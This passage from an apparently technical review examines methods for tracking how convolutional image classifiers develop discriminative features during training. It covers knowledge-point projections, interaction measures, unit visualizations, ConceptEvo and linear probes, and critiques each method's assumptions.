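This formula does not include the feature's length. Li and colleagues account for length by assuming that each feature is a clean vector plus random noise, and that the noise is equally large for short and long vectors. Noise of size 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but a vector of length 5 by only 11 degrees. The direction of a long feature is therefore more reliable, so κ should increase with length.

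Li and colleagues found the exact relation by simulation. They drew 10,000 clean features, added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and measured how well the noisy directions still agreed. If R is the length of the average of the noisy unit vectors and d is the number of dimensions, the estimate is

κ = R(d − R²) / (1 − R²)

In three dimensions, an R of 0.5 gives a concentration of about 1.8, and an R of 0.9 gives about 10.4.

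### Fitting the projection to whole images

Whole images come first, because they determine where the classes lie. Li and colleagues take the feature vector f just before the network's last layer and multiply it by a matrix M, which gives a vector g of three numbers. The probability of class c for image x is then

Q(c | x) = π_c · exp[κ(‖g‖) · cos(μ_c, g)] / Σ_j π_j · exp[κ(‖g‖) · cos(μ_j, g)]

where μ_c is the direction of class c, π_c is its overall share, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The fit alternates between two steps. With M fixed, they choose the directions and shares that make the projected features most likely. Then they hold those fixed and adjust M so that Q comes closer to the probabilities the network itself gives. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two sets of probabilities are the same.

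The labels are not used to adjust M. If the network classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, a good projection places the photograph near "cat".

After training, similar classes lay close together, such as cat and dog, dining table and pizza, and two species of albatross. As a check, Li and colleagues correlated the length of g with the uncertainty of the network's prediction. The correlations were between −0.84 and −0.95 across five network-dataset combinations, compared with −0.77 to −0.89 for DRPR, the most similar of the older projection methods they tried. One would expect a strong correlation, though, because the fit can reproduce an uncertain prediction only by making g short or placing it between classes.

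### Fitting the projection to regions

A separate matrix, Λ, turns each regional feature into a vector h of three numbers. Because a network gives no class probabilities for a single region, Λ is fitted to match the similarity between images instead.

Two images count as similar if the network's class scores for them point in similar directions. To compare the images using the projection, the method pairs each region of one image with the most similar region of the other and sums the logarithms of these similarities, weighting each region r by its importance wᵣ. The fit adjusts Λ until the resulting similarities reproduce the network's. Suppose a cat and a dog sit in front of the same wall. The wall patches match perfectly, but the network's scores for the two photographs differ. The projection can reproduce that difference only if the wall has little weight and the projected features of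 the two heads point in different directions.

A further loss aligns the regions with the class directions found for whole images. It decreases as Σᵣ wᵣ · cos(g, hᵣ) increases, which turns the important regions of an image towards the image's own projected feature. Li and colleagues give this alignment loss a tenth of the weight of the similarity loss, but it still pushes every important region of a cat photograph towards "cat". Because one matrix is used for all images, the loss cannot do this to a wall that looks the same behind cats and dogs, but it can if the wall appears only behind cats, in which case the projection would correctly show a spurious cue.

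The importance weights come from a separate model, which is fitted to match the same similarities between images but uses the raw regional features. It estimates a weight for each channel as well as each region. The region weights within an image are non-negative and sum to 1, so they rank the regions of that image but do not measure how much evidence it contains.

This method assumes that regions contribute independently, like words in a text when their order is ignored. Separate patches that indicate the class only in combination, like the red and blue dots in the earlier example, would therefore look non-discriminative.

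### Counting knowledge points

Once a regional feature has a direction and a length, the formula for Q also gives it a probability for each class. Li and colleagues call the feature a knowledge point if its highest class probability is above 0.4, and they call the point reliable if that class is the true one. They measure quality by the share of knowledge points that are reliable.

The table gives the calculated effect of the concentration for ten equally likely classes, assuming a feature has a cosine of 0.9 to each class it favours and −0.1 to all the others.

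| Classes favoured | Concentration | Highest class probability | Knowledge point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.23 | No |
| One | 2 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Two | 2 | 0.32 | No |
| Two | 3 | 0.42 | Yes |

In the top two rows, the feature points in the same direction and differs only in concentration. It becomes a knowledge point at a concentration of about 1.8. A region can therefore enter the count because its feature has grown longer, even though it still supports the same class.

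The bottom row shows a weakness of the threshold. A patch of fur that fits "cat" and "dog" equally well can be a knowledge point at 0.42 for each, although it doesn't separate the two. A threshold of 0.5 or more would exclude it. Li and colleagues chose 0.4 as a compromise, because a high threshold leaves few regions to count and a low one lets in regions that are not very discriminative. How strict 0.4 is also depends on the number of classes, since it is four times chance with ten classes and 80 times chance with 200.

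### Growth during training

Li and colleagues applied the method to the convolutional networks VGG-16, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. The photographs came from Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), COCO 2014 (a collection of everyday scenes) and CUB-200. They selected ten classes at random from each dataset, because hundreds of class directions would make the three-dimensional pictures unreadable. Before training, they cropped the COCO and CUB-200 photographs to the annotated boxes, which removed much of the background.

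For VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the projected features of whole images gradually become more discriminative over nine snapshots between iterations 200 and 31,200. Regional features from the network's last convolutional layer, conv_53, also become more discriminative, as well as more reliable.

Both the total number of knowledge points and the number of reliable ones grow during training in VGG-16 and ResNet-34. A larger share of knowledge points is reliable in high layers. In VGG-16, for example, the share is larger in conv_53 than in conv_33, which is about halfway up the convolutional stack. Knowledge points in high layers also lie on the object more often than those in low layers.

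Li and colleagues also made VGG-16 misclassify the photographs by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for a person to see. Most regions that became important for the wrong class had not been important for the original one, and the important regions changed mainly in high layers.

### How good the importance estimates are

Li and colleagues checked their importance weights against Shapley values. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a team's winnings among its players. For a network, the players are image regions and the winnings are the output. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that region is added, taken over every possible order of adding the regions.

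Suppose a network's score for "cat" is 0 when the head and body are both hidden, 6 with only the head visible, 2 with only the body visible, and 10 with both. The head adds 6 if it is revealed first and 8 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. The body adds 2 or 4, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values sum to the full score of 10.

In the photographs Li and colleagues show, the maps of importance weights look much like those of Shapley values for all five combinations of network and dataset. This is useful evidence because Shapley values measure effects on the network's output and the importance weights do not. But the comparison is by eye, and Li and colleagues report no numerical measure of the agreement.

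They do give figures for a different comparison, between the length of a projected regional feature and its importance weight. The two correlate at between 0.76 and 0.82 on average, with standard deviations between images of 0.09 to 0.18. This supports interpreting length as importance, but it isn't fully independent evidence. The weights are part of both losses used to fit the projection, and a region with a large weight has more influence on how the matrix stretches its feature. The correlation therefore mainly shows that the fit worked as intended.

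### One projection for all checkpoints, or a new one each time

Li and colleagues do not state whether they fitted the projection once or again at every checkpoint, a choice that affects the results. They plot features from different iterations in a common set of class directions, and a video shows regional features moving along smoothed paths during training. These plots and the video could come from either a single fixed projection or separate projections aligned with one another.

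Fitting a single projection to the finished network makes the paths comparable but the early counts doubtful. Suppose channel 3 responds to cats' ears at iteration 200, but channel 7 does so instead by the end of training. The projection gives weight to channel 7 and ignores channel 3. The ears would look non-discriminative at iteration 200 even if the network was already using them to recognise cats, and some growth in the count would be inevitable.

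Refitting avoids this problem but makes the paths doubtful. Rotating all the features and class directions together leaves every cosine unchanged, so two equally good fits can differ by any rotation. A feature might then appear to move between two checkpoints when only the axes have rotated.

The number of knowledge points closely follows the network's confidence, even when the projections are refitted. In the first iterations, the network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes, so a projection that copies them will produce few knowledge points whatever the features contain. A linear probe trained on the labels might find class information in the features that the network's output doesn't yet reflect. No count is reported for untrained weights, so there is no random-network baseline.

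Comparisons between layers raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues rescaled each layer's features to match the average length in conv_53, so that they could use the same threshold throughout. If the reference length came from the same checkpoint, longer features in conv_53 would raise the concentration in every other layer too. The count in a low layer could then grow without any change in that layer, because regions like the one in the first two rows of the table would cross the threshold.

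Despite these problems, discriminative regions probably do grow during training, because a network that begins by guessing and ends by classifying well must have acquired discriminative features somewhere. The problems do make it hard to trust the curves on how fast this happens and in which layer it happens first.

### Whether the network "uses" non-discriminative patterns

The figure that best illustrates the claim shows individual regions that are not discriminative in the low layers of VGG-16 but become so in the high layers. Li and colleagues chose these regions because they were reliable knowledge points in conv_53.

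This selection would produce a similar picture even if the layers did not differ in quality. If 10 per cent of regions were reliable knowledge points in each layer, independently of the other layers, then only 10 per cent of the regions chosen for qualifying in the top layer would also qualify in any given lower layer. The chosen regions would therefore appear to become discriminative on the way up.

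When Li and colleagues count all knowledge points, the reliable share is higher in conv_53 than in conv_33, so the layers of real networks do differ. This comparison is independent of the selected regions, but it is affected by how much of the image each feature covers, since receptive fields grow with depth. Where a low-layer feature covers a patch of fur, a high-layer feature may cover a head simply because it also takes in the ears and eyes.

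Features in low layers also lose detail before the comparison. Li and colleagues reduced every layer's grid to the size of the highest one, which is 14 × 14 for VGG-16. The grid at conv_12 (the second layer) is 16 times as fine in each direction, so each remaining position represents 256 original ones. If the reduction averages them, it could erase a sharp edge pattern that helps distinguish a school bus from a lifeboat. The projection then compresses what is left into three dimensions. "Non-discriminative" here means that this procedure found no clear preference, so the low layer may still contain class information.

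In one sense the claim is true by construction, because VGG-16 has no path around its low layers and everything in conv_53 is computed from their output. But a regional feature in conv_53 combines many lower-layer positions, and the figure traces only one. The patch at that position may be non-discriminative while another a few pixels away is already discriminative for the class and contributes most of the evidence.

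Li and colleagues did not remove or alter any non-discriminative features, so their results support the claim that these features are "needed" only in the weakest sense, that they are present in lower layers.

In another experiment, they trained student networks to imitate one layer of a finished teacher network, a procedure called knowledge distillation. The students generally had fewer reliable knowledge points than the teacher, and their other layers differed considerably from the teacher's even when the imitated layer matched well. A student that imitated a layer near the output had fewer reliable points in its convolutional layers than one that imitated conv_53. Similar features near the output can apparently depend on rather different regional features in lower layers, so the teacher's set is probably not the only one that works.

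### Patches that act together

Li and colleagues treat regions as independent. Quanshi Zhang, who supervised that work, has since led studies with other colleagues on how regions act in combination. The basic quantity in these studies is the interaction. In the cat example, the head alone adds 6 and the body alone adds 2, but together they add 10. The extra 2 is the interaction between head and body, and the Shapley values of 7 and 3 divide it equally.

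For a larger set S of patches, the definition removes everything that smaller groups within S already explain:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T)

Here v(T) is the network's output when only the patches in T are visible, and |S|, the number of patches in S, is the order of the interaction. These are AND interactions, because hiding any one patch removes the effect. The studies also use OR interactions, whose effect remains as long as at least one of the patches is visible. For example, either of two spotted patches may be enough to suggest a spotted coat. The method splits the network's output between the two kinds to minimize the total size of all interactions.

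Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions*, tracked these quantities through training runs of 512 epochs. They divided a feature map near the input into 8 × 8 patches (7 × 7 for images of handwritten digits), chose ten patches at random away from the border, and hid different combinations of them by replacing the hidden patches with zeros. Ten patches give 1,024 combinations of visible and hidden patches, and each combination requires a separate run of the higher layers.

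Before training, interactions among a medium number of patches dominate. In the first phase of training, these fade along with interactions among many patches, until mostly interactions among very few patches remain. In the second phase, the number of patches per interaction gradually rises again. The same sequence appeared in several convolutional networks on four image collections, and in networks for text and three-dimensional shapes.

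Medium orders dominate at first largely because there are more sets of medium size. Ten patches can form 10 single-patch sets, 45 pairs and 252 sets of five. If an untrained network gives every set a random effect of the same typical size, order 5 will be about 25 times as strong in total as order 1. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result, which provides a random-network baseline and shows that the first phase begins from noise rather than learned features.

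### When the second phase begins

Overfitting means that a network learns details of the training images that don't help with new ones. Its usual sign is a widening gap between the loss on training images and the loss on test images. Zhang and colleagues took the epoch at which this gap began to widen as the boundary between the phases, so their report that the second phase starts when overfitting does is partly true by definition. They did observe that most networks had mainly interactions of the lowest orders just before that epoch.

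Two further results connect high orders with overfitting. Higher-order interactions in training images were less similar to those in test images of the same class. Zhang and colleagues also gave wrong labels to 0.17 per cent of the training images, and the networks used interactions of much higher order for these than for correctly labelled ones, which makes sense because no simple shared pattern can explain why one particular picture of a 7 is labelled 2. Some high-order interactions may still be useful, since in the second phase the networks learned generalisable and overfitted features at the same time, and test accuracy kept rising.

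Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, offer a mathematical explanation that treats training as a gradual reduction of noise in the network's weights. An interaction of order k is calculated by adding and subtracting 2^k outputs, so if each output has independent noise of variance σ², the interaction has noise of variance 2^k σ². They calculate which interactions a network would learn if it fitted its final outputs as well as possible under that noise.

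For one interaction considered alone, their solution reduces to a simple fraction. The network learns 1/(1 + 4^k σ²) of the interaction's final strength.

| Order of the interaction | Share learned at σ² = 0.01 | Share learned at σ² = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

When the noise is high, only simple (low-order) interactions remain, and complex ones appear as it falls. The full solution is more complicated because interactions overlap, but Ren and colleagues prove that the advantage of low-order interactions still shrinks as the noise falls.

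Ren and colleagues compared the theory with real networks and report a good match at each epoch. However, they took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the noise level for each epoch to give the best fit, which made a match easier to achieve. Given the final interactions, the theory thus explains the order in which they appear, but not when they appear or why training ends with them. It also mainly covers the second phase of training. For the first phase, they argue more informally that training removes the random initial interactions as it approaches the best solution under heavy noise.

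### Later versions of the account

*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes the two phases by how interaction strength is distributed over orders. Before the loss gap opens, strength declines steadily from low orders to high. Afterwards, the network adds interactions with a spindle-shaped distribution, which bulges at the middle orders. An untrained network has the same distribution, which fits the idea that overfitted interactions resemble noise. The bulge could also appear whenever many small effects spread over all possible sets, because there are more sets of medium size.

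He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, divide training into three phases by testing whether each interaction generalises. They train a second network on the test images and count an interaction in the original network as generalisable if the second network also has it, with the same sign and above a minimum strength. In early epochs, the original network loses many interactions that fail this test and gains a few simple ones that pass. It then learns more complex interactions, which pass less often, and the test loss levels off. In the last phase, nearly all new interactions are complex and fail the test, and the gap between training and test loss keeps widening.

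He and colleagues call the learning of non-generalisable interactions the direct cause of the gap, but their evidence is that the two develop together. To show a cause, they would have to prevent the network from learning such interactions and see whether the gap closes. Their test of whether an interaction generalises also depends on the second network, which can overfit the test images or use different patterns to solve the task, so an interaction that fails the test may still be useful.

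Two more recent papers use different measurements. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) splits each training update into parts by interaction order, and the average size of each part measures how strongly the network is learning that order. This tracks learning more directly than comparing checkpoints does, because it separates what training is currently changing from what the network has already learned. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) again hides image patches by replacing features in a low layer, but it looks for a small set of interactions that reproduces the network's outputs within a chosen tolerance.

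### Objections to explaining a network by interactions

The case for interactions rests on the claim that they represent a network's reasoning faithfully. Ren and colleagues acknowledge published criticism of explanations constructed after training. They cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations can do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and co-authors, who described failures in health care. They also concede that a simple substitute model may reproduce a network's outputs while working quite differently inside. These criticisms were aimed at this general type of explanation rather than at interactions in particular.

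Ren and colleagues respond with theorems. The most prominent is that the interactions always sum to the network's output, whichever patches are hidden. This is true of any function, including an untrained network. For example, showing or hiding each of two patches gives four possible outputs, and four numbers (the base value, two single-patch effects and one pair effect) reproduce them exactly.

The stronger claim, that a few interactions are enough, depends on a theorem that assumes the network has no interactions of very high order and that its average confidence falls steadily, and not too fast, as more patches are hidden. Those conditions are plausible for a finished classifier but less certain at an early checkpoint, where the response to hidden patches may still be erratic. The method can also freely divide the output between AND and OR interactions, which helps keep the list short,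 so a short list alone doesn't prove that the network works by those rules.

A more practical limitation for studying image regions is that the order of an interaction gives the number of patches involved but not their location. The definition also allows only the ten randomly sampled patches to be hidden. If the cat's head lies among the other 54, it stays visible in all 1,024 versions of the image, and its effect never appears as an interaction.

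A low-order interaction also doesn't mean that a patch separates the classes by itself. In the earlier example of red and blue dots, images of class A have both dots or neither. Suppose the network's output is 3 for A and −3 for B, and that hiding a dot makes it look absent. For an image with both dots, the output is 3 when both are hidden, −3 when only one is visible, and 3 when both are visible. Using AND interactions alone, each dot has an effect of −6 and the pair has an effect of 12. The measure therefore counts two strong first-order interactions, even though each dot is equally common in A and B across the collection.

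## What single units respond to as training proceeds

A regional feature includes every channel of a layer at one position, while a single channel is often called a unit. Researchers can search for the pictures that make a unit respond most strongly, and repeat the search at every checkpoint to see how its responses change during training. For example, a unit may respond to any dark patch in early epochs and to birds' heads in late ones. If units that respond to class-specific parts regularly start out responding to generic features, the discriminative features could develop from the generic ones.

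### Drawing what excites a unit

In an early study of how units change during training, Zeiler and Fergus trained a network with five convolutional layers on ImageNet for 70 epochs. They picked units at random from each layer and looked at them at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. For each unit and epoch, they found the training image that produced the strongest activation and traced that activation back to the pixels.

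To show what activates a unit, Zeiler and Fergus set all other activations in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse. Pooling is hard to reverse because it keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. If the values are 1, 7, 3 and 2, only the 7 is passed on, and its position is lost. Zeiler and Fergus therefore recorded the position during the forward pass and put the 7 back there during the reverse pass, with zeros in the other three places. They then removed negative values, as ReLU does, and applied flipped versions of the layer's filters to reach the layer below. The resulting image looks like a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. When they covered those structures in the photograph, the unit's activity dropped, so the images do show what drives the unit.

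In the finished network, units in layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and units in layer 3 to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 had units for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects such as keyboards. Visualizations of what the units responded to settled within a few epochs for the low layers, but only after 40 to 50 epochs for the high layers.

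Part of that gap may come from the display. Suppose a unit for dogs' faces has an activation of 10.1 on a photo of a terrier and 10.0 on a photo of a spaniel. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the order, and the display then switches from one dog to the other although the unit has hardly changed. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the sudden jumps in their visualizations to a change in which image activates the unit most. Nobody would notice such a switch in a low layer, because ImageNet contains many nearly identical edges. A high-layer unit can therefore look unsettled for longer than it is.

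If most of the gap is real, stable input from the low layers was not enough for the high layers to settle quickly. The high layers kept changing for dozens of epochs after the low layers had settled. Combining low-layer features may take that long. The drawings can't show whether the high layers needed those particular features.

The series also begins after one epoch of training, with no untrained network for comparison. This comparison matters because the backward pass resembles guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when the higher layers received random weights. The recorded locations of the maxima depend on the photograph, so even random filters might produce something that looks like part of it.

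### One pattern for each class

No single unit stands for a class, so Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, leave the units out and search the pixels directly for one pattern per class. Their method pastes part of one picture, the canvas, onto photographs of other classes and looks for the part that most reliably makes the network give the wanted answer. If x_c is the canvas, xₙ a photograph of another class and m a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, the network receives

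x̃ = m · x_c + (1 − m) · xₙ

The search adjusts the mask and leaves the network alone. It minimises

−log f_y(x̃) + α‖m‖₁ / n

where f_y is the probability of the wanted class y, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, n is the size of the image, and α, at about 0.2, sets the price of using more pixels. The mask starts at 0.5 everywhere. After five passes through the photographs of other classes, Zhao and colleagues keep the pixels with the highest mask values, usually 5 per cent of the image, and discard the rest. They repeat the search on several canvases and keep the pattern with the lowest loss.

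A pattern's predictive power measures how much of the class it captures, and is its success rate divided by the network's accuracy on real images of the class. If the network recognises 94 per cent of real cats, and adding the pattern makes it classify 56 per cent of other photographs as cats, the pattern's predictive power is about 0.6. This was roughly the average for patterns of 5 per cent in finished networks. Smaller patterns had very little predictive power.

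They applied the search to a ResNet-50 at five points in its training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Five per cent of such an image is about 51 pixels.

| Epoch | Test accuracy | What the patterns look like |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | Simple horizontal or vertical structures |
| 5 | 52% | Connections between those structures |
| 10 | 69% | Simple object shapes |
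| 50 | 79% | Finer shapes |
| 100 | 94% | Finer shapes |

This sequence occurs over time in the network as a whole and is unrelated to the order of the layers. The simple patterns of early epochs are more likely to be crude discriminative features than generic ones from which the network later makes discriminative features. Accuracy is already at three times chance, and the search selects pixels because they raise the probability of one class at the expense of the others. For example, a horizontal band at epoch 3 might favour "ship" over "deer" because ships tend to appear in front of a horizon.

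It is less clear how much the patterns depend on the canvas. Zhao and colleagues usually take canvases from the photographs of the class that the network classifies most confidently, and pixels cut from a photograph of a deer will tend to look like a deer. When they tested finished networks with a plain white canvas, the patterns still had visible shapes. When they let the search recolour the canvas as well, the ImageNet patterns lost all recognisable form and most of their pixels moved to the corners. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to regions where the network has learned little and is easy to fool. The recolouring result shows that a pattern can lead the network to predict a class without resembling the object, so the resemblance comes partly from the limits they put on the search.

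Two features of the method also make epochs harder to compare. The most confidently classified photographs can differ between checkpoints, which brings back the problem of the terrier and the spaniel. And if every pattern has the same number of pixels, the series can't show whether the discriminative region grows or shrinks.

### Units from different checkpoints in one space

Li and colleagues' projection makes some comparisons between checkpoints doubtful, whether it is fitted once or refitted at every checkpoint. *ConceptEvo* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead describes each unit by which images excite it, from a set that stays the same throughout training.

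The method starts from a fully trained network, the base model. For every unit, it collects the images that produce the highest peak anywhere on the unit's activation map. It then gives each unit a vector and adjusts the vectors until units that share many of these images lie close together and randomly paired units lie far apart. Next, it gives each image a vector, chosen so that the average over a unit's images is as close as possible to the unit's vector.

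This makes it easy to add a unit from any other checkpoint, or from a different network trained on the same images. One finds the images that excite it most and averages their vectors:

v = (1/|X|) · Σ_{x∈X} vₓ

A unit's position is the average of the vectors of the images it responds to most strongly. Suppose photographs of cats lie at (2, 0) and photographs of cars at (−2, 0). At epoch 5, a unit responds to dark discs, so its four strongest images are two cats, whose eyes are dark discs, and two cars, whose wheels are. This puts the unit at (0, 0). By epoch 200, all four images are of cats, and the unit has moved to (2, 0).

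A unit with random weights will also land near (0, 0), because its strongest images have nothing in common. The space comes from a finished network and reflects the similarities that matter there, so it may not distinguish a unit that reliably detects a simple shape from one that detects nothing in particular. This is the distinction most needed to determine whether simple features come first.

To test the space, Park and colleagues showed people sets of example patches and asked them to pick out the units that belonged together. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.90 for groups from the base model and 0.86 for groups that mixed networks and epochs. People also described the groups in their own words. Descriptions of the same group had an average similarity of 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.28 for descriptions in general and 0.455 for groups that the researchers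 had put together by hand. The groups are therefore meaningful to people even across checkpoints, though rather less so than hand-picked ones.

### Spreading out and collapsing

As a VGG-16 trains successfully, its units spread out over the space. Park and colleagues measure this spread by differential entropy, which is higher when values are more scattered. It rose from 1.60 at epoch 0 to 2.09 at epoch 207, mostly before epoch 5. The exact values differ between versions of the paper, but entropy rises in each. The averaging would produce some of this growth anyway, since units leave the middle of the space as soon as the images that activate them most start to resemble one another.

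Training with too high a learning rate had the opposite effect. In a VGG-16 trained at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the entropy fell from 1.89 at epoch 12 to −1.52 at epoch 13. The cloud of units therefore shrank about thirtyfold, if it kept its shape and the entropy uses natural logarithms. The units that remained active responded only to low-level patterns such as plain backgrounds. Accuracy fell to almost zero and did not recover in another 40 epochs. An InceptionV3, another convolutional network, lost less variety at epoch 71 and recovered.

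The collapsed network shows that low-level features alone are not enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Nobody has tested whether they are necessary by removing them and leaving the rest in place.

Overfitting had a smaller effect on how units changed. Park and colleagues trained a VGG-16 without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to discourage memorisation. As its training accuracy rose from about 25 to 50 per cent, its units moved an average distance of 1.11, compared with 1.34 in the normal network. For ConvNeXt, a newer architecture, the corresponding figures were nearly the same, at 1.35 and 1.39. Park and colleagues call this slower evolution, but they compare distance for the same gain in accuracy, not for the same number of epochs.

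### Scoring a change for one class

Units move for many reasons, and most moves have little to do with any given class. Park and colleagues therefore estimate whether a unit's change between two checkpoints, t and t′, helps the network recognise class c. For an image x, they calculate

S(x) = ∇h_c(Zᵗ(x)) · ΔZ(x)

Zᵗ(x) is the layer's activation at the earlier checkpoint, and h_c is the score that the layers above compute for class c. ΔZ(x) is the change in the one unit's activation map from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, with zeros for all other units. Suppose the map has two positions. The gradient of the "bow tie" score is 0.5 at the first and 0.2 at the second, and the unit's activation rises by 2 at the first and falls by 1 at the second. Then S is 0.5 · 2 − 0.2 · 1 = 0.8, so the change would push the score up.

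The importance of a change to a class is the share of that class's images for which S is positive, meaning that the change helped. In a VGG-16, one unit switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change scored 0.92 for "bow tie". Other important changes for this class produced units that respond to necks and faces. These are good clues to a bow tie but don't define one, so a high score can reflect a unit learning a spurious cue as readily as one learning to detect the object. Only about 0.5 per cent of changes scored above 0.8.

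The score counts signs, so a change that helps slightly in 92 of 100 images ranks above one that helps a lot in 60. The gradient also comes from the earlier checkpoint, so S measures how the old upper layers would respond to the unit's new behaviour. Those layers have also changed by the later checkpoint and may use the unit quite differently.

S also uses the score of only one class, so, like a single-class heat map, it can reflect a change that raises every class's score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

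### Putting the old activations back

To check the scores, Park and colleagues replaced some units' activation maps at the later checkpoint with the maps the same units had produced for the same image at the earlier one. If the changes mattered, accuracy should fall.

They did this for VGG-16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, at the epochs where training accuracy came closest to 25, 50 and 75 per cent. These were epochs 5, 21 and 207 for VGG-16, and 1, 3 and 96 for ConvNeXt. They ranked the units of each layer by importance, split them into four equal groups (128 units each in a layer of 512), and reverted one group at a time, because reverting the units one by one would have taken too long. They then averaged the change in accuracy over the layers. They used 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with 128 images per class, and repeated the procedure five times.

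Reverting the top quarter of units lowered accuracy most, and the drop shrank with each lower group. Reverting a random quarter had an effect between those of the two middle groups, roughly as expected from a mixture of all four. Reverting the bottom quarter sometimes raised accuracy. The averages hardly varied between repetitions. For VGG-16 between epochs 21 and 207, the standard deviation was about 0.0001 for training accuracy and 0.0002 for test accuracy. So the score ranks changes by their effect on accuracy, at least for groups of units.

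The random quarter is a useful control, since any mismatch between old activations and new upper layers could reduce accuracy. But it controls only for the number of units reverted. If the top-ranked units had also changed the most, reverting them would disturb the upper layers more for that reason alone. A better control would revert less important units whose activations had changed by the same amount.

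The rise in accuracy for the bottom quarter also may not mean that the network recognises those classes better. Accuracy for a class is measured only on images of that class, so a network that labelled every image "bow tie" would get every bow tie right. Undoing a change that favoured other classes can therefore raise accuracy on bow ties just by making the network predict "bow tie" more often.

### What reverting says about need

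Suppose that reverting the unit for hands to its earlier state, when it responded to orange circles, made the network much worse at recognising bow ties. This would show that the finished network relies on the unit's new behaviour, but not that the unit had to respond to orange circles first. Testing that would require keeping the unit from ever responding to orange circles during training and seeing whether a unit for hands still appeared.

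A drop also can't be attributed to the unit alone, because its old activation map was computed with all the layers below in their old state too. Restoring the map therefore removes the effect on this unit of whatever those layers have learned since. The unit's own filter may not have changed at all.

The absence of a drop can be just as misleading. Suppose three units respond to cats' ears and each adds 3 to the lead of "cat" over "dog", while dog-like fur subtracts 4. The lead is 9 − 4 = 5. If one unit is reverted to a state in which it ignores ears, the lead falls to 2 and the output is still "cat". If all three are reverted, the lead is −4 and the output becomes "dog". Reverting the units one at a time would suggest that ears don't matter, although they decide the class. Park and colleagues' groups reduce this problem but don't show which units in a group are responsible.

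Even a perfect version of the test would apply only to the one trained network it was run on. Another network might recognise bow ties by their shape and never develop a unit for hands.

### Directions instead of units

Following single units can mislead, because a network can also spread a feature over several units. For example, if cats' ears activate units 3 and 7, and car wheels activate units 3 and 9, the images that activate unit 3 most strongly will be a mixture of ears and wheels, even though the network distinguishes the two.

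Sparse autoencoders are a way around this. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in a layer's activation space and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them. Ideally, ears and wheels then get an entry each. A crosscoder extends the idea to several checkpoints by learning one shared set of entries with a separate direction for each checkpoint:

aₜ(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,ₜ

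Here aₜ(x) is the activation vector at checkpoint t, fⱼ(x) is the strength of entry j in image x, and dⱼ,ₜ is the direction of entry j at that checkpoint. If the direction for "cat's ear" is near zero in length at epoch 1 and long at epoch 50, the feature has appeared in between. If the direction keeps its length but turns, the feature has moved to other units. Someone looking only at single units could mistake this for one concept disappearing and another appearing.

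A drawback of the shared strengths is that they depend on all checkpoints, so the late network helps determine what counts as an ear. At epoch 5, the network may respond only to pointed shapes. Since ears are pointed, its activations will still vary with the strength of "cat's ear", and the entry will get a direction of nonzero length. A faint early trace of a discriminative feature may therefore be the non-discriminative feature that preceded it.

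### Exciting a unit and deciding a class

A visualization of what activates a unit doesn't show which part of a given photograph determines how the network classifies it. The images that most strongly activated one layer 5 unit in Zeiler and Fergus's network seemed to have nothing in common, until the visualizations showed that the unit responded to the grass in the background. The network might use grass as a spurious cue for sheep, or its later layers might ignore it, and the visualization would look the same either way.

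The fur channel in the 2 × 2 example of the cat and the wall has the same problem. The images that activate it most would be full of furry animals, so it would look like a cat detector, although its weights for "cat" and "dog" were equal. If training later changed its weight for "dog" from 1 to 0, the cat's body would become discriminative, but the same images would still activate the channel most.

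The images that activate a unit most strongly represent only the extreme end of its response range. A unit whose top images are all cats may respond almost as strongly to thousands of images of dogs, so researchers measure class selectivity over many images rather than just the top few. The unit may also hardly respond to an ordinary photograph of a cat.

ConceptEvo's space records which images excite a unit but not where in each image the activation peaks, so it can miss a change in the region the unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to goldfinches at epoch 20 and to the thistles they sit on at epoch 100. If the same photographs stay at the top of its list, the unit doesn't move in the space, although the region it responds to has shifted from the bird to the background. The example patches would reveal the shift, but only to someone who looked at that unit.

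## Probes of class information by layer, position and epoch

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts an image's class from all the units of a layer together, whereas a search for the most exciting images examines one unit at a time. The probe's accuracy over thousands of ordinary images measures how easily the class can be extracted from that layer. By fitting one probe per layer at every checkpoint, researchers can see in which layers, and when in training, the class becomes easy to extract.

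### Fitting a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. To fit one, they freeze the network, run labelled images through it and record the features h of the chosen layer. They then train a classifier

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W has one row of weights per class and b has one constant per class. Training adjusts only W and b, so the measurement leaves the network as it was. The loss of such a classifier has no false minima, so a poor score means that the features are hard to read, not that the probe got stuck.

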